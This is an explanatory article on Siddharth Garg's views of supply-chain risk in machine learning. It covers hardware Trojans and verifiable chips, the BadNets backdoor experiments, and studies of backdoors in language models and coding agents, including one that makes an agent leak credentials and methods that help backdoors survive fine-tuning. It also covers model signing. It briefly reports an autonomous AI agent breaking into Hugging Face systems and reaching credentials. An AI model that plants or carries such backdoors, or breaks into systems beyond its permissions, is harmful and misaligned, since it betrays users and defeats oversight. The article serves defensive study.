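# Siddharth Garg's views on supply-chain risks in machine learning

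## Who is Siddharth Garg, and why does he distrust outsourced training?

Siddharth Garg is an engineering professor at New York University (NYU) who works on computer chips, machine learning and the security of both. *BadNets* (2017), which he wrote with NYU colleagues Tianyu Gu and Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, showed that whoever trains a neural network can hide behaviour in it that the customer's own tests will miss. Few users train such networks from scratch. The rest pay a cloud company to do it or download a network that a stranger has already trained. In his talks, Garg has compared these customers to a chip designer who sends a blueprint to a distant factory and cannot easily tell whether the chip that comes back matches it. He worked on this problem in chip manufacturing for years before he turned to neural networks.

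### Training, weights and backdoors

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. To train it, an algorithm runs labelled examples through the network, measures how far each output is from the correct label, and changes the weights to reduce the error. In symbols, it looks for the weights Θ that minimize the sum of L(F_Θ(x), z) over all the training examples, where x is an input, z its correct label, F_Θ(x) the network's output and L a measure of error. Nobody can solve this exactly for a large network, so training programs look for a good approximation. The user then measures the trained network's accuracy on a validation set, which is a set of labelled examples kept out of training.

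Outsourced training means that another party, such as a cloud provider, trains a network for the user. Training the image-recognition networks of 2017 often took weeks on many processors, more than most users owned. As evidence that researchers were renting them, Gu and colleagues noted that the price of an Amazon machine with 16 graphics processors rose to $144 an hour, the maximum possible, two days before a big conference deadline. This example doesn't quite match the attack they studied, in which the user sends off a description of the network and gets back finished weights, because someone who rents a machine may still run the training code personally.

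A cheaper option is to start from a pretrained model, which somebody else has already trained. The early layers of an image network detect edges and simple shapes, which are useful for almost any picture, so a user can keep those layers and retrain only the rest for a new task. This is called transfer learning, and its common form, fine-tuning, can take a few hours on one processor. Users find pretrained models in public online collections, called model zoos in the 2010s and now mostly called model hubs. In the expanded 2019 journal version of the paper, Gu, Liu and colleagues counted transfer learning as partly outsourced training, because a stranger has set most of the weights before the user begins.

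A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret feature, called the trigger. Garg and his co-authors called a network with a backdoor a BadNet. Their usual example is a road-sign reader that recognises stop signs correctly until someone puts a particular sticker on one, which it then reads as a speed-limit sign.

### A chip from someone else's factory

Garg earned his doctorate in electrical and computer engineering at Carnegie Mellon University in 2009 and taught at the University of Waterloo before joining NYU in 2014, according to his NYU Tandon faculty page, *Siddharth Garg*. Many companies in his field design chips but own no factory, so they send the blueprint to a foundry, often abroad. Because the foundry has the whole design, a dishonest one could copy it, sell extra chips on the black market, or add a hardware Trojan, a malicious change to the circuit.

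Making chips domestically is often a poor alternative to outsourcing. In *Verifiable ASICs* (2016), Wahby, Howald and colleagues, including Garg, counted 13 top-end foundries in five countries. India's domestic chipmaking technology was 25 years behind the state of the art and about 100 million times worse when measured by chip area times energy use.

In an October 2016 interview, IEEE's *Ensuring Chip Integrity* (2016), Garg explained why testing may not reveal deliberate changes to an outsourced chip. Design companies had verified chips for at least two decades, he said, but they were looking for honest mistakes by checking that the design met its specification. Someone who alters a chip on purpose will make sure the change has no effect during testing, perhaps by having it activate only after the chip has been in use for some time. He also cited a paper by other researchers, who made a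 tiny change to a chip's blueprint so that a certain sequence of instructions would give an ordinary program the highest level of privilege on the machine. That sequence serves the same purpose as the trigger in *BadNets*, which came out a year later.

His early answer was to withhold some information about a chip from the foundry making it. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) gave him a CAREER award, its grant for promising young faculty, worth $500,000 over five years, as NYU Tandon announced in *National Science Foundation Award Will Secure Microchip Design and Manufacturing*. The project ran from June 2016 to May 2021. Its abstract, *Re-thinking Electronic Design Automation Algorithms for Secure Outsourced Integrated Circuit Fabrication*, describes two techniques. Split manufacturing divides a chip among several foundries so that none of them sees enough to make a targeted change.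 Logic encryption adds a digital key that only the designer knows and that the chip needs to work properly. Designers had been adding both as extra steps at the end. Garg proposed to rewrite the design software to account for security, along with speed and power, at every stage.

Hiding a design has a poor record, though, partly because of Garg's own work, and that experience gives him good reason to want a proof. On its page *Hardware Security*, his NYU group describes an attack he published in 2015 that worked out disguised circuits in minutes, a task that earlier work had claimed would take hundreds of years. The group adds that attackers have since beaten every proposed defence of this type, and that no general, cheap and provably secure one exists.

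### How an untrusted chip can prove its answers

An ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit) is a chip built for one job. *Verifiable ASICs* pairs a fast chip from an untrusted foundry, the prover, with a slower one from a trusted source, the verifier. The verifier might come from an old domestic factory, or be a processor that predates any worry about Trojans. The scheme works like this:

1. The designer writes the intended computation as a circuit of additions and multiplications, arranged in layers, so that each layer uses only the results of the one before.
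2. The untrusted foundry makes the prover, and somebody the designer trusts wires it to the verifier and to nothing else.
3. In use, the prover takes an input x and returns an output y, which may be wrong.
4. The verifier sends random challenges about the last layer. The replies reduce the claim "y is correct" to a claim about the layer before it. The same step then repeats, layer by layer, back towards the input.
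5. The final claim concerns only x, which the verifier already has. It checks that claim directly and rejects y if anything fails to match.

The protocol treats the values in each layer as points on a polynomial. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at very few points, so a false claim will almost certainly fail when checked at a randomly chosen point that the prover could not predict. The verifier always accepts a correct y from a prover that follows the protocol. The chance that it accepts a wrong y is below (⌈log |y|⌉ + 5d log G) / |F|, where |y| is the length of the output, d the number of layers, G the number of operations in a layer and |F| the size of the number system, typically a large prime. With 20 layers of 1,024 operations, 1,024 outputs and a prime near 2^61, the chance is less than one in two quadrillion. This bound holds however the foundry altered the chip and however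 much computing power the prover has.

The verifier's work for each answer grows with d·log G plus the length of the input and output, while doing the computation itself would take d·G steps. Wahby and colleagues designed both chips, under the name Zebra, and used detailed modelling and measurement to estimate the resources they would need. The pair beat a trusted chip working alone only when the prover's technology was more than a decade ahead of the verifier's and the job fitted naturally into tens of thousands of additions and multiplications. The gain in those cases was a factor of two or three. Programs with many comparisons or bitwise operations fit badly because they turn into enormous circuits. The operator also needs regular deliveries of a hard drive loaded with precomputed data. Wahby and colleagues conceded that verification adds a very high overhead compared with simply trusting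 the foundry.

The proof only guards against wrong answers. A Trojan that leaks a secret key while computing correctly would pass, so the scheme relies on the assumption that the prover can communicate only with the verifier.

### Where the comparison with training holds, and where it breaks

In both trades, customers who lack the means to do a job outsource it, then test the result on inputs they choose. A supplier can therefore make the bad behaviour depend on an input that no tester would think to try. The early ideas for detection are also similar. In the 2016 interview, Garg mentioned methods that flag parts of a circuit that lie dormant during testing. A year later, Gu and colleagues suggested looking for sections of a network that never activate during validation, and fine-pruning, a later defence, removes dormant neurons.

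This approach fails for neural networks at step 1 of the list above, because someone has to write down the intended computation before a chip can prove that it carried it out. Nobody can do that for a network that reads road signs, since people train such networks because they cannot write out the rule that leads from a photograph to "stop sign". The user has only labelled examples and a target accuracy. *BadNets* formally defines a backdoored network as one whose answers on triggered inputs differ from those of an honestly trained network. The user cannot make that comparison, because anyone who already had the honest network would not have needed the trainer.

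So the chip method can show that a model was run correctly, but not that the model itself is safe. SafetyNets, a 2017 system from Garg's group, lets a cloud server prove that it applied a given set of weights correctly. If those weights contain a backdoor, the server can still prove that it computed the backdoored answer correctly. The trusted but weaker partner, which checks every answer in the chip scheme, also offers much less protection when training is outsourced. In Gu, Liu and colleagues' account, a simpler model that the user trains in-house can help set the accuracy that the outside model has to reach, but a backdoored model also reaches it.

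One could instead try to verify the training, since a training run has a recipe that specifies the data, algorithm and settings. *BadNets* expresses hope for such techniques, but they would help a customer who chose the recipe much more than someone who downloads a finished model from a stranger. Inspecting the data afterwards is no substitute. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), a paper on commercial fine-tuning services, describes a case in which an employee of the provider adds backdoor examples to the training set and removes them once training is over.

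A model's user is better off than a chip's user in one respect, because anyone who knows that a model file is bad can replace it. Garg called hardware "immutable" in the 2016 interview, meaning that a malicious change in a chip may be impossible to patch even after someone finds it.

### What Garg has said, and what others said

The press covered *BadNets* in August 2017 and mostly quoted Dolan-Gavitt. He told Quartz that the growth of outsourced training "kind of set off alarm bells for us", and all the direct quotations in that article are his. He is also the only person quoted directly in the passage from Wired's story that NYU reproduces under the title *Even Artificial Neural Networks Can Have Exploitable 'Backdoors'*. Wired's writer mentions "Garg's Post-it", the note that served as a trigger, but quotes Dolan-Gavitt saying "it seems that no one is thinking about this issue".

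Garg presented the paper himself in a 2017 contributed talk, *BadNets*, at a security workshop of the NeurIPS machine-learning conference (then called NIPS). His clearest statement to the press came on 21 August 2018, when NYU announced a three-year, $900,000 NSF grant in *Seeking a New Element in Artificial Intelligence* (2018). He said that engineers can test and debug ordinary software before they deploy it and verify that it works as they expect, but "There's nothing analogous for AI systems". Taken literally, that goes too far, because checking a model against a validation set is a test. It makes more sense as a remark about the lack of a specification to check the model against. He was also announcing a project to build such tools, and other people have since built some. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), for instance, reports groundwork for a scanner.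 The closing quotation in the NYU release, about knowing when one has tested a system enough, is again Dolan-Gavitt's.

Garg explicitly connected the two halves of his work in *Building Trustworthy Computing Systems*, a talk at the Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur on 13 January 2020. In the abstract, he says users have reason to be sceptical of their computers because a handful of offshore foundries make the advanced chips and a "potentially untrusted" cloud does more and more of the computationally intensive work, especially deep learning.

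About a year later he spoke more bluntly about other people's models. He and his colleagues had examined networks that remove identity from photographs of faces while keeping the expression. They built one that passed all the existing privacy checks but secretly stored the person's identity in the edited picture, where they could recover it every time. In remarks that NYU Tandon published, Garg said the results "sound a note of caution" about such tools when third parties design them. This is probably the closest his quoted remarks come to a general warning about third-party models, though he limited it to tools that sanitise data.

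The abstract for Garg's October 2023 talk at the Tata Institute of Fundamental Research (TIFR) in India treats both cloud computing and chip manufacturing as work that weak clients hand to powerful outsiders. It then covers verifiable chips, the risk that a cloud provider trains a model maliciously or returns wrong outputs, and privacy. His group's undated page, *Secure Machine Learning*, states the worry most briefly: "users rarely train DNNs from scratch" (a DNN is a deep neural network). The group asks there whether an untrusted cloud could return a network that has the architecture the user ordered and behaves normally on ordinary inputs but misbehaves on the attacker's.

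None of this is an accusation against a particular company. Based on their attacks, Gu and colleagues advised choosing a trustworthy provider and getting pretrained models from trusted sources through channels that protect the files.

Between 2024 and 2026, Garg appears to have said little or nothing in public about open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, or about today's model hubs. His quoted remarks on language models from those years concern chip design. He led the work on VeriGen, a model that writes Verilog, the language engineers use to describe circuits. His team made it by fine-tuning CodeGen-16B, an open-source model from Salesforce. In the remarks that NYU Tandon quotes, he discusses how scarce Verilog is online and how much smaller a specialised model can be, but not whether a downloaded model can be trusted. This omission isn't evidence of his view either way.

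## Why can ordinary testing miss a backdoor?

A validation set normally contains only ordinary inputs, so a backdoored network can score as well as one without a backdoor unless the user happens to test an input with the trigger. Gu and colleagues formalized this idea as a threat model, which states what the attacker and the user each know and can do, and tested it on handwritten digits and road signs.

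### What the user checks, and what the attacker has to achieve

The user chooses the network's architecture, meaning the number of layers, their sizes and the function each neuron applies. The trainer receives the architecture and the training data and returns weights, Θ′. The user then computes A(F_Θ′, D_valid), the network's accuracy on a validation set the trainer has never seen, and accepts the network if it reaches a target accuracy, a*.

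Write P(x) = 1 if an input x contains the trigger and P(x) = 0 if it doesn't. Let Θ* be the weights that an honest trainer would have returned. A malicious trainer needs weights Θ_adv that meet two conditions:

1. A(F_Θadv, D_valid) ≥ a*, so that the user accepts the network.
2. For every x with P(x) = 1, F_Θadv gives a different label from F_Θ*. The attacker may want one particular wrong label or be content with any.

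The attacker may do anything during training, even set the weights by hand, but can't change the architecture, because the user would notice. This rules out the obvious way to build a backdoor, which is to add a second network that detects the trigger and overrides the first one's output. It was therefore uncertain in 2017 whether the attack would work. The experiments tested whether the weights of a single standard network could perform the normal task and also implement the backdoor.

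Clean validation images all have P(x) = 0, so they test only the first condition, and collecting more of them doesn't help. Even a triggered image included by accident would barely change the measured accuracy, since one extra mistake among 10,000 images lowers it by 0.01 percentage points. The user also can't try every possible input. The digit images had 28 × 28 pixels, and even if each pixel could only be black or white, there would be about 10^236 possible images.

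### Handwritten digits

The digit reader without a backdoor was a small standard network that got 99.5% of images right. Gu and colleagues used two triggers, a single bright pixel and a small pattern of pixels. They put both in the bottom right corner, after checking that it was dark in every ordinary image. In one version of the attack, the BadNet was meant to read each digit with a trigger as the next one up, so that a 3 became a 4.

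On clean images, the average error was 0.50% for the honestly trained network and 0.48% for the BadNet, so a user comparing those scores would, if anything, choose the BadNet. On triggered images, the BadNet failed to give the attacker's chosen label an average of only 0.56% of the time, so the attack worked on more than 99% of them.

Checking the error rate for each digit separately wouldn't have helped much. The BadNet made more mistakes than the clean network on 4s (0.40% against 0.20%) and fewer on 9s (0.99% against 1.19%), and no digit's error rate changed by more than 0.2 points. Gu and colleagues also tried the single-pixel trigger on all 90 pairings of a digit with a different target digit. The error rate on clean images stayed between 0.45% and 0.67%, and at most 0.09% of triggered images did not get the attacker's label.

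### Road signs

The road-sign study used 8,612 US images, sorted into stop signs, speed limits and warnings, and a standard network that finds a sign in a picture and then classifies it. The triggers were stickers about the size of a Post-it note. Gu and colleagues trained a separate BadNet for each:

| Network | Average accuracy on clean images | Triggered stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|
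| Honest | 90.0% | not reported |
| BadNet, yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| BadNet, picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| BadNet, picture of a flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

In their introduction, they write that accuracy on clean images dropped by less than 1%. That is true of the yellow square and the flower, but the bomb version lost 2.9 points. Much of the damage was in one class, as accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. Another BadNet, which gave signs with a yellow square a random wrong label, got only 1.3% of them right but also lost 3.6 points on clean images. (The sticker itself confuses an honest network a little, whose accuracy on the same images was 82.0%.)

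Whether a user would reject these networks depends on the user's accuracy target, a*. All of them pass at a target of 85%, but the bomb and random-label versions fail at 88%. A user who set a separate target for each type of sign would have a good chance of catching the bomb version. Ordinary testing can therefore expose a backdoor that noticeably lowers normal accuracy, but the yellow square and flower versions show that an attacker can mostly avoid lowering it.

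Gu and colleagues demonstrated the attack physically with a single photograph. They stuck a yellow Post-it on a real stop sign near their office, and the BadNet labelled it a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. This shows that the trigger doesn't have to be added digitally, but not how often the attack would work on a moving car, whose camera captures a sign from many distances and angles.

### Retraining on Swedish signs

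The next experiment concerned a user who downloads the US network and adapts it to Swedish signs, which come in five classes. This user keeps the early, convolutional layers and retrains the last three from scratch on clean Swedish images. Gu and colleagues compared the results for three starting points:

| US network before retraining | Clean Swedish signs | Triggered Swedish signs |
|---|---|---|
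| Honest | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| BadNet | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Strengthened BadNet | 68.3% | 45.1% |

The backdoor still worked after retraining, but its effect was weaker. The retrained BadNet classified 61.6% of triggered signs correctly, 8.6 points less than the honestly trained network's 70.2%. The 25% drop reported in the abstract matches only the strengthened version, which scored 45.1%, or 25.1 points less. In that version, the attacker had amplified the neurons that respond to the trigger before releasing the network.

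Strengthening the backdoor also lowered accuracy on clean signs. Gu and colleagues report a 3% drop, but accuracy in their results was 68.3%, which is 4.4 points below the honest network and 6.6 below the ordinary BadNet. At the highest setting they tried, accuracy was 30.8% on triggered signs and 59.4% on clean ones. They give results for the strengthened networks only on Swedish signs, so it is unclear whether those networks would have passed a check on US signs, which the user could have run before retraining. But a user with no honest network for comparison would have little reason to find 68.3% suspicious.

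This test favoured the attacker because the user did not retrain the last convolutional layer, which contains the neurons that respond to the trigger. Retraining the whole network might have weakened the backdoor further. The experiment also measured only lost accuracy, not whether the attacker could still choose which wrong label the network gave. Garg's NYU group writes on its website that backdoor behaviours persist after retraining for a new task, but the evidence for that claim is this one kind of retraining on one pair of datasets.

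### From accuracy tests to privacy checks

Garg's team later extended the argument to another kind of test. In *Subverting Privacy-Preserving GANs*, Liu, Tan and Garg (2021) studied tools that redraw a picture of a face to change the identity but keep the expression. A GAN, or generative adversarial network, is an image generator trained against networks that evaluate its output. These tools come with no proof that the identity is gone. Testers usually train a second network to identify the person in the original picture, and pass the tool if that network performs poorly. The second network learns from ordinary pictures in the weak version of this check and from the tool's own output in the strong version.

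Liu and colleagues' rigged tool hides the identity as a code in tiny changes to the picture. They first tried it on images of six stylised characters. The weak check identified 18% of the originals with the rigged tool and 17% with the honest one, about the rate expected from guessing. The strong check identified 30% with either tool. The attackers, who knew where to look, recovered the identity every time. On photographs of eight real people, the weak check identified 14% with the honest tool and 18% with the rigged one, and the strong check identified 29% and 30%, while the attackers recovered 97%. In another version, they hid enough information to rebuild a close likeness of the original photograph.

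This tool has no trigger and leaks on every picture, including the ones the user tests. The check fails because the guesser never learns to read the code. In that respect the result is worse for the user than *BadNets*, since better test images wouldn't have solved the problem. But the attackers had more freedom, because they could add layers to the network.

Both datasets were small, and Liu and colleagues expected the check's scores to change with more data or a different guesser. They took this as one more sign that such checks are unreliable. Garg's warning about third-party tools in NYU Tandon's *Researchers discover that privacy-preserving tools leave private data unprotected* (2021) follows the paper almost word for word, so it reflects Liu's and Tan's views as much as his.

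### Do backdoors in language models survive further training?

All of these experiments used small image networks. Language models are much larger, and developers now routinely retrain ones that others built. For example, the software company Cursor built its coding model Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model. Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly find that ordinary fine-tuning greatly weakens a simple backdoor but often doesn't remove it completely, and that an attacker who plans for fine-tuning can make a backdoor last.

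In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) planted a BadNets-style backdoor, triggered by rare words, in three small models and then fine-tuned them on clean examples of the same task. The attack's success rate fell from 100% to 70% in the smallest model. In the other two it fell from 87% to 4% and from 46% to zero, though the attack that started at 46% was already weak before this fine-tuning.

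Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, studied backdoors in coding agents, which are models that edit and run code by themselves. A trigger comment in the code made the agent send a file of credentials to the attacker. The trigger worked every time at first. After clean fine-tuning, it worked 8%, 20% and 7% of the time in models with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights. The developer then used reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, but this barely changed the rates (7%, 20% and 8%). Even a 7% success rate could be useful to an attacker who can plant the comment in many places.

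In other experiments, fine-tuning removed less. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), a backdoor that leaks the developer's hidden instructions still worked about 40% of the time after fine-tuning on an unrelated task. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) ran 115 experiments for *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*. Further fine-tuning erased about 56% of the backdoors, while the rest persisted, weakened or began to set off a different action. Their fine-tuning wasn't typical, however, because they used it to install a second backdoor. When a model started with several backdoors, only about 36% of them disappeared.

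Zhan and colleagues offer a simple account of why some survive. Let L be the model's error at producing the attacker's output, so that a low L means a strong backdoor. One small step of clean fine-tuning changes it to approximately

L − η G_bd · G_cl

where η is the size of the step, and G_bd and G_cl are the gradients of the backdoor error and the clean error, that is, the directions in which each rises fastest. If the two point in broadly opposite directions, the product is negative and clean training wears the backdoor away. If they roughly agree, clean training reinforces it by accident. The product was negative for the plain backdoor in all three coding models. It holds only for small steps, so it can't predict a whole training run.

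An attacker can try to make the two directions agree before releasing the model. Zhan and colleagues did this and also made the backdoor stronger. In the 7-billion-weight model, the backdoor then worked 76% of the time after both stages of training, up from 20%. In the other two models it reached 22% and 36%. Cui and colleagues used a related idea and kept 99–100% success in all three of their models. When they fine-tuned one of these on new tasks alone, success dropped to 67%, but the model also got worse at its original task. A user might mix in clean examples of the original task to preserve that skill, but doing so brought the backdoor's success back to 100%.

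The evidence is more divided on backdoors that enter during pretraining, the first and longest stage, when a model learns from huge amounts of web text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion weights. Their pretraining backdoors did not survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, but they called earlier findings on whether such backdoors survive inconclusive.

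A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, did get backdoors to survive. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text, then trained the models into command-line agents with clean data. When the trigger was an ordinary file path containing a company's name, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of prompts in the largest model, which had 4 billion weights, and on 13.1% in the smallest. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, the largest model's rate was 10.5%. This measure favors the attacker because a prompt counts as a success if any of 32 attempts works, so a backdoor that fired on 8% of attempts would score about 93%.

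The two studies used different backdoors and different later training, so they don't contradict each other. Hu and colleagues' attack goes beyond the threat model in *BadNets* because the trainer is honest and the attacker is an outsider who posts text on the web. So a user could choose a trustworthy provider and still receive the backdoor.

In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), mixing clean data with poisoned data in the same training run sometimes strengthened the poison instead of diluting it. Poisoned examples that had little effect alone produced a backdoor once similar clean examples were added. This doesn't show that retraining on clean data afterward strengthens a backdoor.

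Poisoned models can score as well as unpoisoned ones on clean tests. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, against 58.3% for the unpoisoned one, and they conclude that such a test gives "no hint" of the backdoor. Souly and colleagues likewise found no significant difference on standard benchmarks. The clearest exception is the largest model in Zhan and colleagues' study. It solved 101 of 300 software problems before they inserted the backdoor and 20 afterwards, a loss that anyone who knew the original model's score would see.

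## What did BadNets recommend for model downloads, and have model hubs followed it?

Gu and colleagues advised model collections to adopt the protections that software distributors already used, above all digital signatures. Model hubs have only partly followed this advice. NVIDIA now signs the models in its own catalogue, but Hugging Face leaves signing to uploaders, and hardly any of them signed their models when researchers last counted, in 2023. Hugging Face also scans every file for malicious code, but these scans aren't designed to find a backdoor in the weights.

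### The Caffe and Keras audits

The experiments with digits and road signs assumed that the user had received a bad network. To see how an outsider might deliver one, Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, a public list of pretrained models for the deep-learning framework Caffe. It listed 39 models when they wrote the 2017 preprint and 44 by the 2019 article. For comparison, Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, counted more than 3 million models on the hub his company had agreed to buy.

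A user of the zoo started at a wiki page that linked to the model's description on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The description linked to the weights, which were often stored on another server because they were too big for GitHub. By convention, it also listed a hash, a short fingerprint of the file that changes if the file changes. Users could compute the hash of their download and compare it with the listed one.

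Many users had no hash to check their downloads against. The preprint reports 22 descriptions without a hash, and the 2019 article reports 20 out of 27. The hash listed for Network in Network, a popular image model, didn't match its file. By 2019 that model's page had 63 stars and 25 comments, none of which mentioned the mismatch. Gu and colleagues suspected that the model's author had updated the weights and forgotten to change the hash.

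They concluded that users were not checking hashes. The lack of comments about mismatches is weak evidence for this, since someone could notice a mismatch without posting about it. Their test of Caffe's official download script is stronger evidence. The script checked hashes correctly, but in the 2019 audit it failed on 22 of the 27 models, so most people were probably downloading by hand.

An attacker could edit the wiki to add a backdoored model or redirect an existing link, or could break into the server that held the weights. If that server used plain HTTP, which is unencrypted, an attacker on the network could also replace the file as the user downloaded it. A backdoored model could then spread beyond Caffe, because people had written scripts to convert Caffe models for TensorFlow, Keras and other frameworks.

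Keras downloaded weights automatically and its code included a hash for each model, but a bug in the download function meant that it never rejected a wrong hash. Gu and colleagues replaced one model's hash with zeros, and Keras loaded the model anyway. They told the developers about the bug. They did not report finding a tampered model in either collection, so the audits are evidence that attacks were possible, but not that any took place.

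### What a hash catches and what a signature adds

Suppose a lab publishes a model file, and a wiki page lists the download link and the file's hash. If an attacker breaks into the server and replaces the file with a backdoored one, a user who checks the hash will notice, because it won't match the one on the wiki.

If the attacker can edit the wiki page instead, the hash doesn't protect the user, because it comes from the same page as the link. The attacker can change the link to lead to m′ and the listed hash to H(m′). The user's check then succeeds, and the user installs the backdoored file.

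A digital signature can detect both attacks. The lab publishes a public key and uses the matching private key to compute a signature from H(m). Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature matches the file. An attacker can still edit the page, but can't make a signature for m′ that passes this check with the lab's public key.

This works only if the user knows which key is the lab's. If the user takes the key from the same wiki page, the attacker can replace it too and sign m′ with their own key. Software distributors have faced the same problem. TUF (The Update Framework), which Gu and colleagues cite as a model, divides signing among several keys with separate roles and puts expiry dates on the signed lists of current files. This limits the damage from one stolen key and prevents an attacker from continuing to pass off an old version as the latest.

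### What Garg and his co-authors asked for

The preprint advises users to download pretrained models only from sources they trust, over connections that protect the files from tampering on the way, and it calls on repositories to make digital signatures mandatory. The 2019 article describes secure hosting as "a first line of defense" and urges repositories to adopt the techniques of secure software distribution, as implemented in TUF. These include "allowing" whoever trained a model to sign it and using hashes to protect its integrity. The later version is more specific about methods but no longer explicitly calls for mandatory signatures. The advice is joint, and neither version attributes any of it to Garg specifically.

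Both versions recommend proof of who made a file and proof that nobody has changed it since. "Provenance" now usually means more than that. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) describes SLSA, a framework for ordinary software that sets out a record of who built a program, with what instructions and settings, and from which components. The equivalent for a model would cover its training data and process. According to an OpenSSF summary of a September 2025 talk, Intel is working on such a record in a project called Atlas, which follows a model from the preparation of its dataset to its use. *BadNets* doesn't recommend such a record. Its advice would stop an outsider from swapping a file, but a signature doesn't show that the signer is honest, so the user still has to decide which trainers to trust.

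### Signing tools arrive in 2025

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released the first stable version of a tool for signing models in April 2025. The project's leaders came from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. In the announcement, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) wrote that nothing on Kaggle or Hugging Face indicated that an uploaded model matched what its makers had intended, and that users could not trace it back to its creator. The Caffe audit had found a similar gap. Google (2025) said the aim was to let users verify that an application runs exactly the model its developers created.

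Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain the format:

1. The signer's program computes a hash for each file in the model, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into pieces the model can read.
2. It puts all the hashes in one list and signs the list.
3. It saves the signature separately, so the model files stay as they were.
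4. The user's program recomputes the hashes and checks them against the signed list. If anyone has altered a file on the list, the check fails.

The signer can use an ordinary key, a company certificate or Sigstore. The Sigstore service issues short-lived keys linked to an online account and records their use in a public log, so users need to know which account a developer signs from but don't have to obtain and keep a long-lived key. Maruseac and colleagues want people to check the signature when a model reaches a hub, when someone chooses it for an application and when someone builds another model from it. They also plan to add standard fields for training data and hardware, which the format doesn't yet have.

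This is close to what *BadNets* recommended, but neither announcement mentions the paper. The similarity may not reflect its influence, especially since both groups were openly borrowing from software security.

OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that NVIDIA and Google's Kaggle have adopted the format. NVIDIA signs models just before it publishes them in its NGC catalogue. But according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), programs that fetch and run models generally don't check the signature unless an engineer sets them up to do so. Caffe's users had a similar problem with hashes, which didn't protect anyone who downloaded a model by hand and skipped the comparison.

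### Hugging Face's optional signatures

Hugging Face has a different and older system. Its models are stored in repositories, and each change, or "commit", carries a name and an email address. Git, the underlying software, lets people enter any name, and Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* invites readers to try this by posing as Elon Musk. Uploaders who want to prove who they are can sign their commits. The site marks a commit "verified" if its signature matches a key on the uploader's account.

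This protects less than signing the complete model, because a commit's signature covers only one set of changes, and the same repository can also contain unsigned commits. Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024) found in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* that Hugging Face didn't publish its users' public keys, and its engineers declined to share them with the researchers. Unless an uploader published their key elsewhere, downloaders had to rely on the site's "verified" mark, which an attacker who controlled the site could fake.

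In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems and reached some internal datasets and several credentials. OpenAI later revealed that its own models had been involved, as Fortune (2026) reported. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models, but users mostly had to take the company's word for it. If the public models had carried their makers' signatures, users with the right keys could have confirmed for themselves that the files were unchanged.

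Very few uploaders sign. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed commits in 132 of 63,182 Hugging Face model repositories, or 0.21%. Schorlemmer and colleagues compared Hugging Face with three collections of ordinary software:

| Collection | Policy on signing | Signed in 2023 | Valid, of those signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central (Java packages) | Required | 97.1% | 72.9% |
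| Docker Hub (packaged applications) | Optional, with a dedicated tool | 1.0% | 100% |
| PyPI (Python packages) | Discouraged, then removed in May 2023 | 0.2% | 48.4% |
| Hugging Face | Optional | 0.1% | 23.9% |

On Hugging Face, about 1,240 of 2.02 million commits were signed, and the site could verify the signatures on only 296, or about one in every 6,800 commits overall. Verification can fail because the uploader hasn't added the key to their account, so an unverified signature isn't necessarily a forgery. The researchers couldn't tell why each signature had failed.

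These figures support the preprint's call for repositories to require signatures over the later wording about allowing them. The four collections differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that a rule would have the same effect on a model hub. But Schorlemmer and colleagues also looked at other possible influences on signing, and found no effect from well-known attacks or official guidance. The guidance included a January 2018 publication on code signing by NIST, the US standards institute, and one from April 2021 by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Both were about software in general, not models. All these counts predate the OpenSSF tool, and nobody appears to have published a comparable count for 2025 or 2026.

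### Signed originals, unsigned copies

Even a developer who signs everything can't protect users who run a different file. People who run language models on their own computers usually download a quantized copy, which stores each weight in fewer bits to save memory. The person who made the copy is often a stranger to both the developer and the user. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, write the process as

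Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E)

where W is the original weights and Q the compressed file. The recipe for compression is θ, C is data that helps decide how to round the weights, and M covers the other parts, such as the tokenizer. E is the computing environment, including the compiler and processor. The developer's signature covers W but not Q. Whoever makes Q could sign it, but could just as easily sign a version with a backdoor.

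One way to check Q is to repeat the compression and see whether the result is identical. Liu and Tsai looked at the 200 most-downloaded repositories on Hugging Face that use GGUF, a common format for compressed models. None of the 198 with usable files recorded enough about how the copy was made for an outsider to repeat the process from the record alone, partly because GGUF has no field for E.

The problem is easier to solve than it sounds from a score of zero. In a trial on four of the repositories, the published details weren't enough to reproduce any of the files of the most common compressed type. Liu and Tsai then supplied a missing compiler setting and, for some models, the missing recipe for each part of the network, and reproduced seven out of eight compressed files bit for bit. Better records would let outsiders catch many copies that had been tampered with. They wouldn't help if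 the original weights were malicious, because a faithful copy would have the same problem.

### Malicious code and backdoored weights

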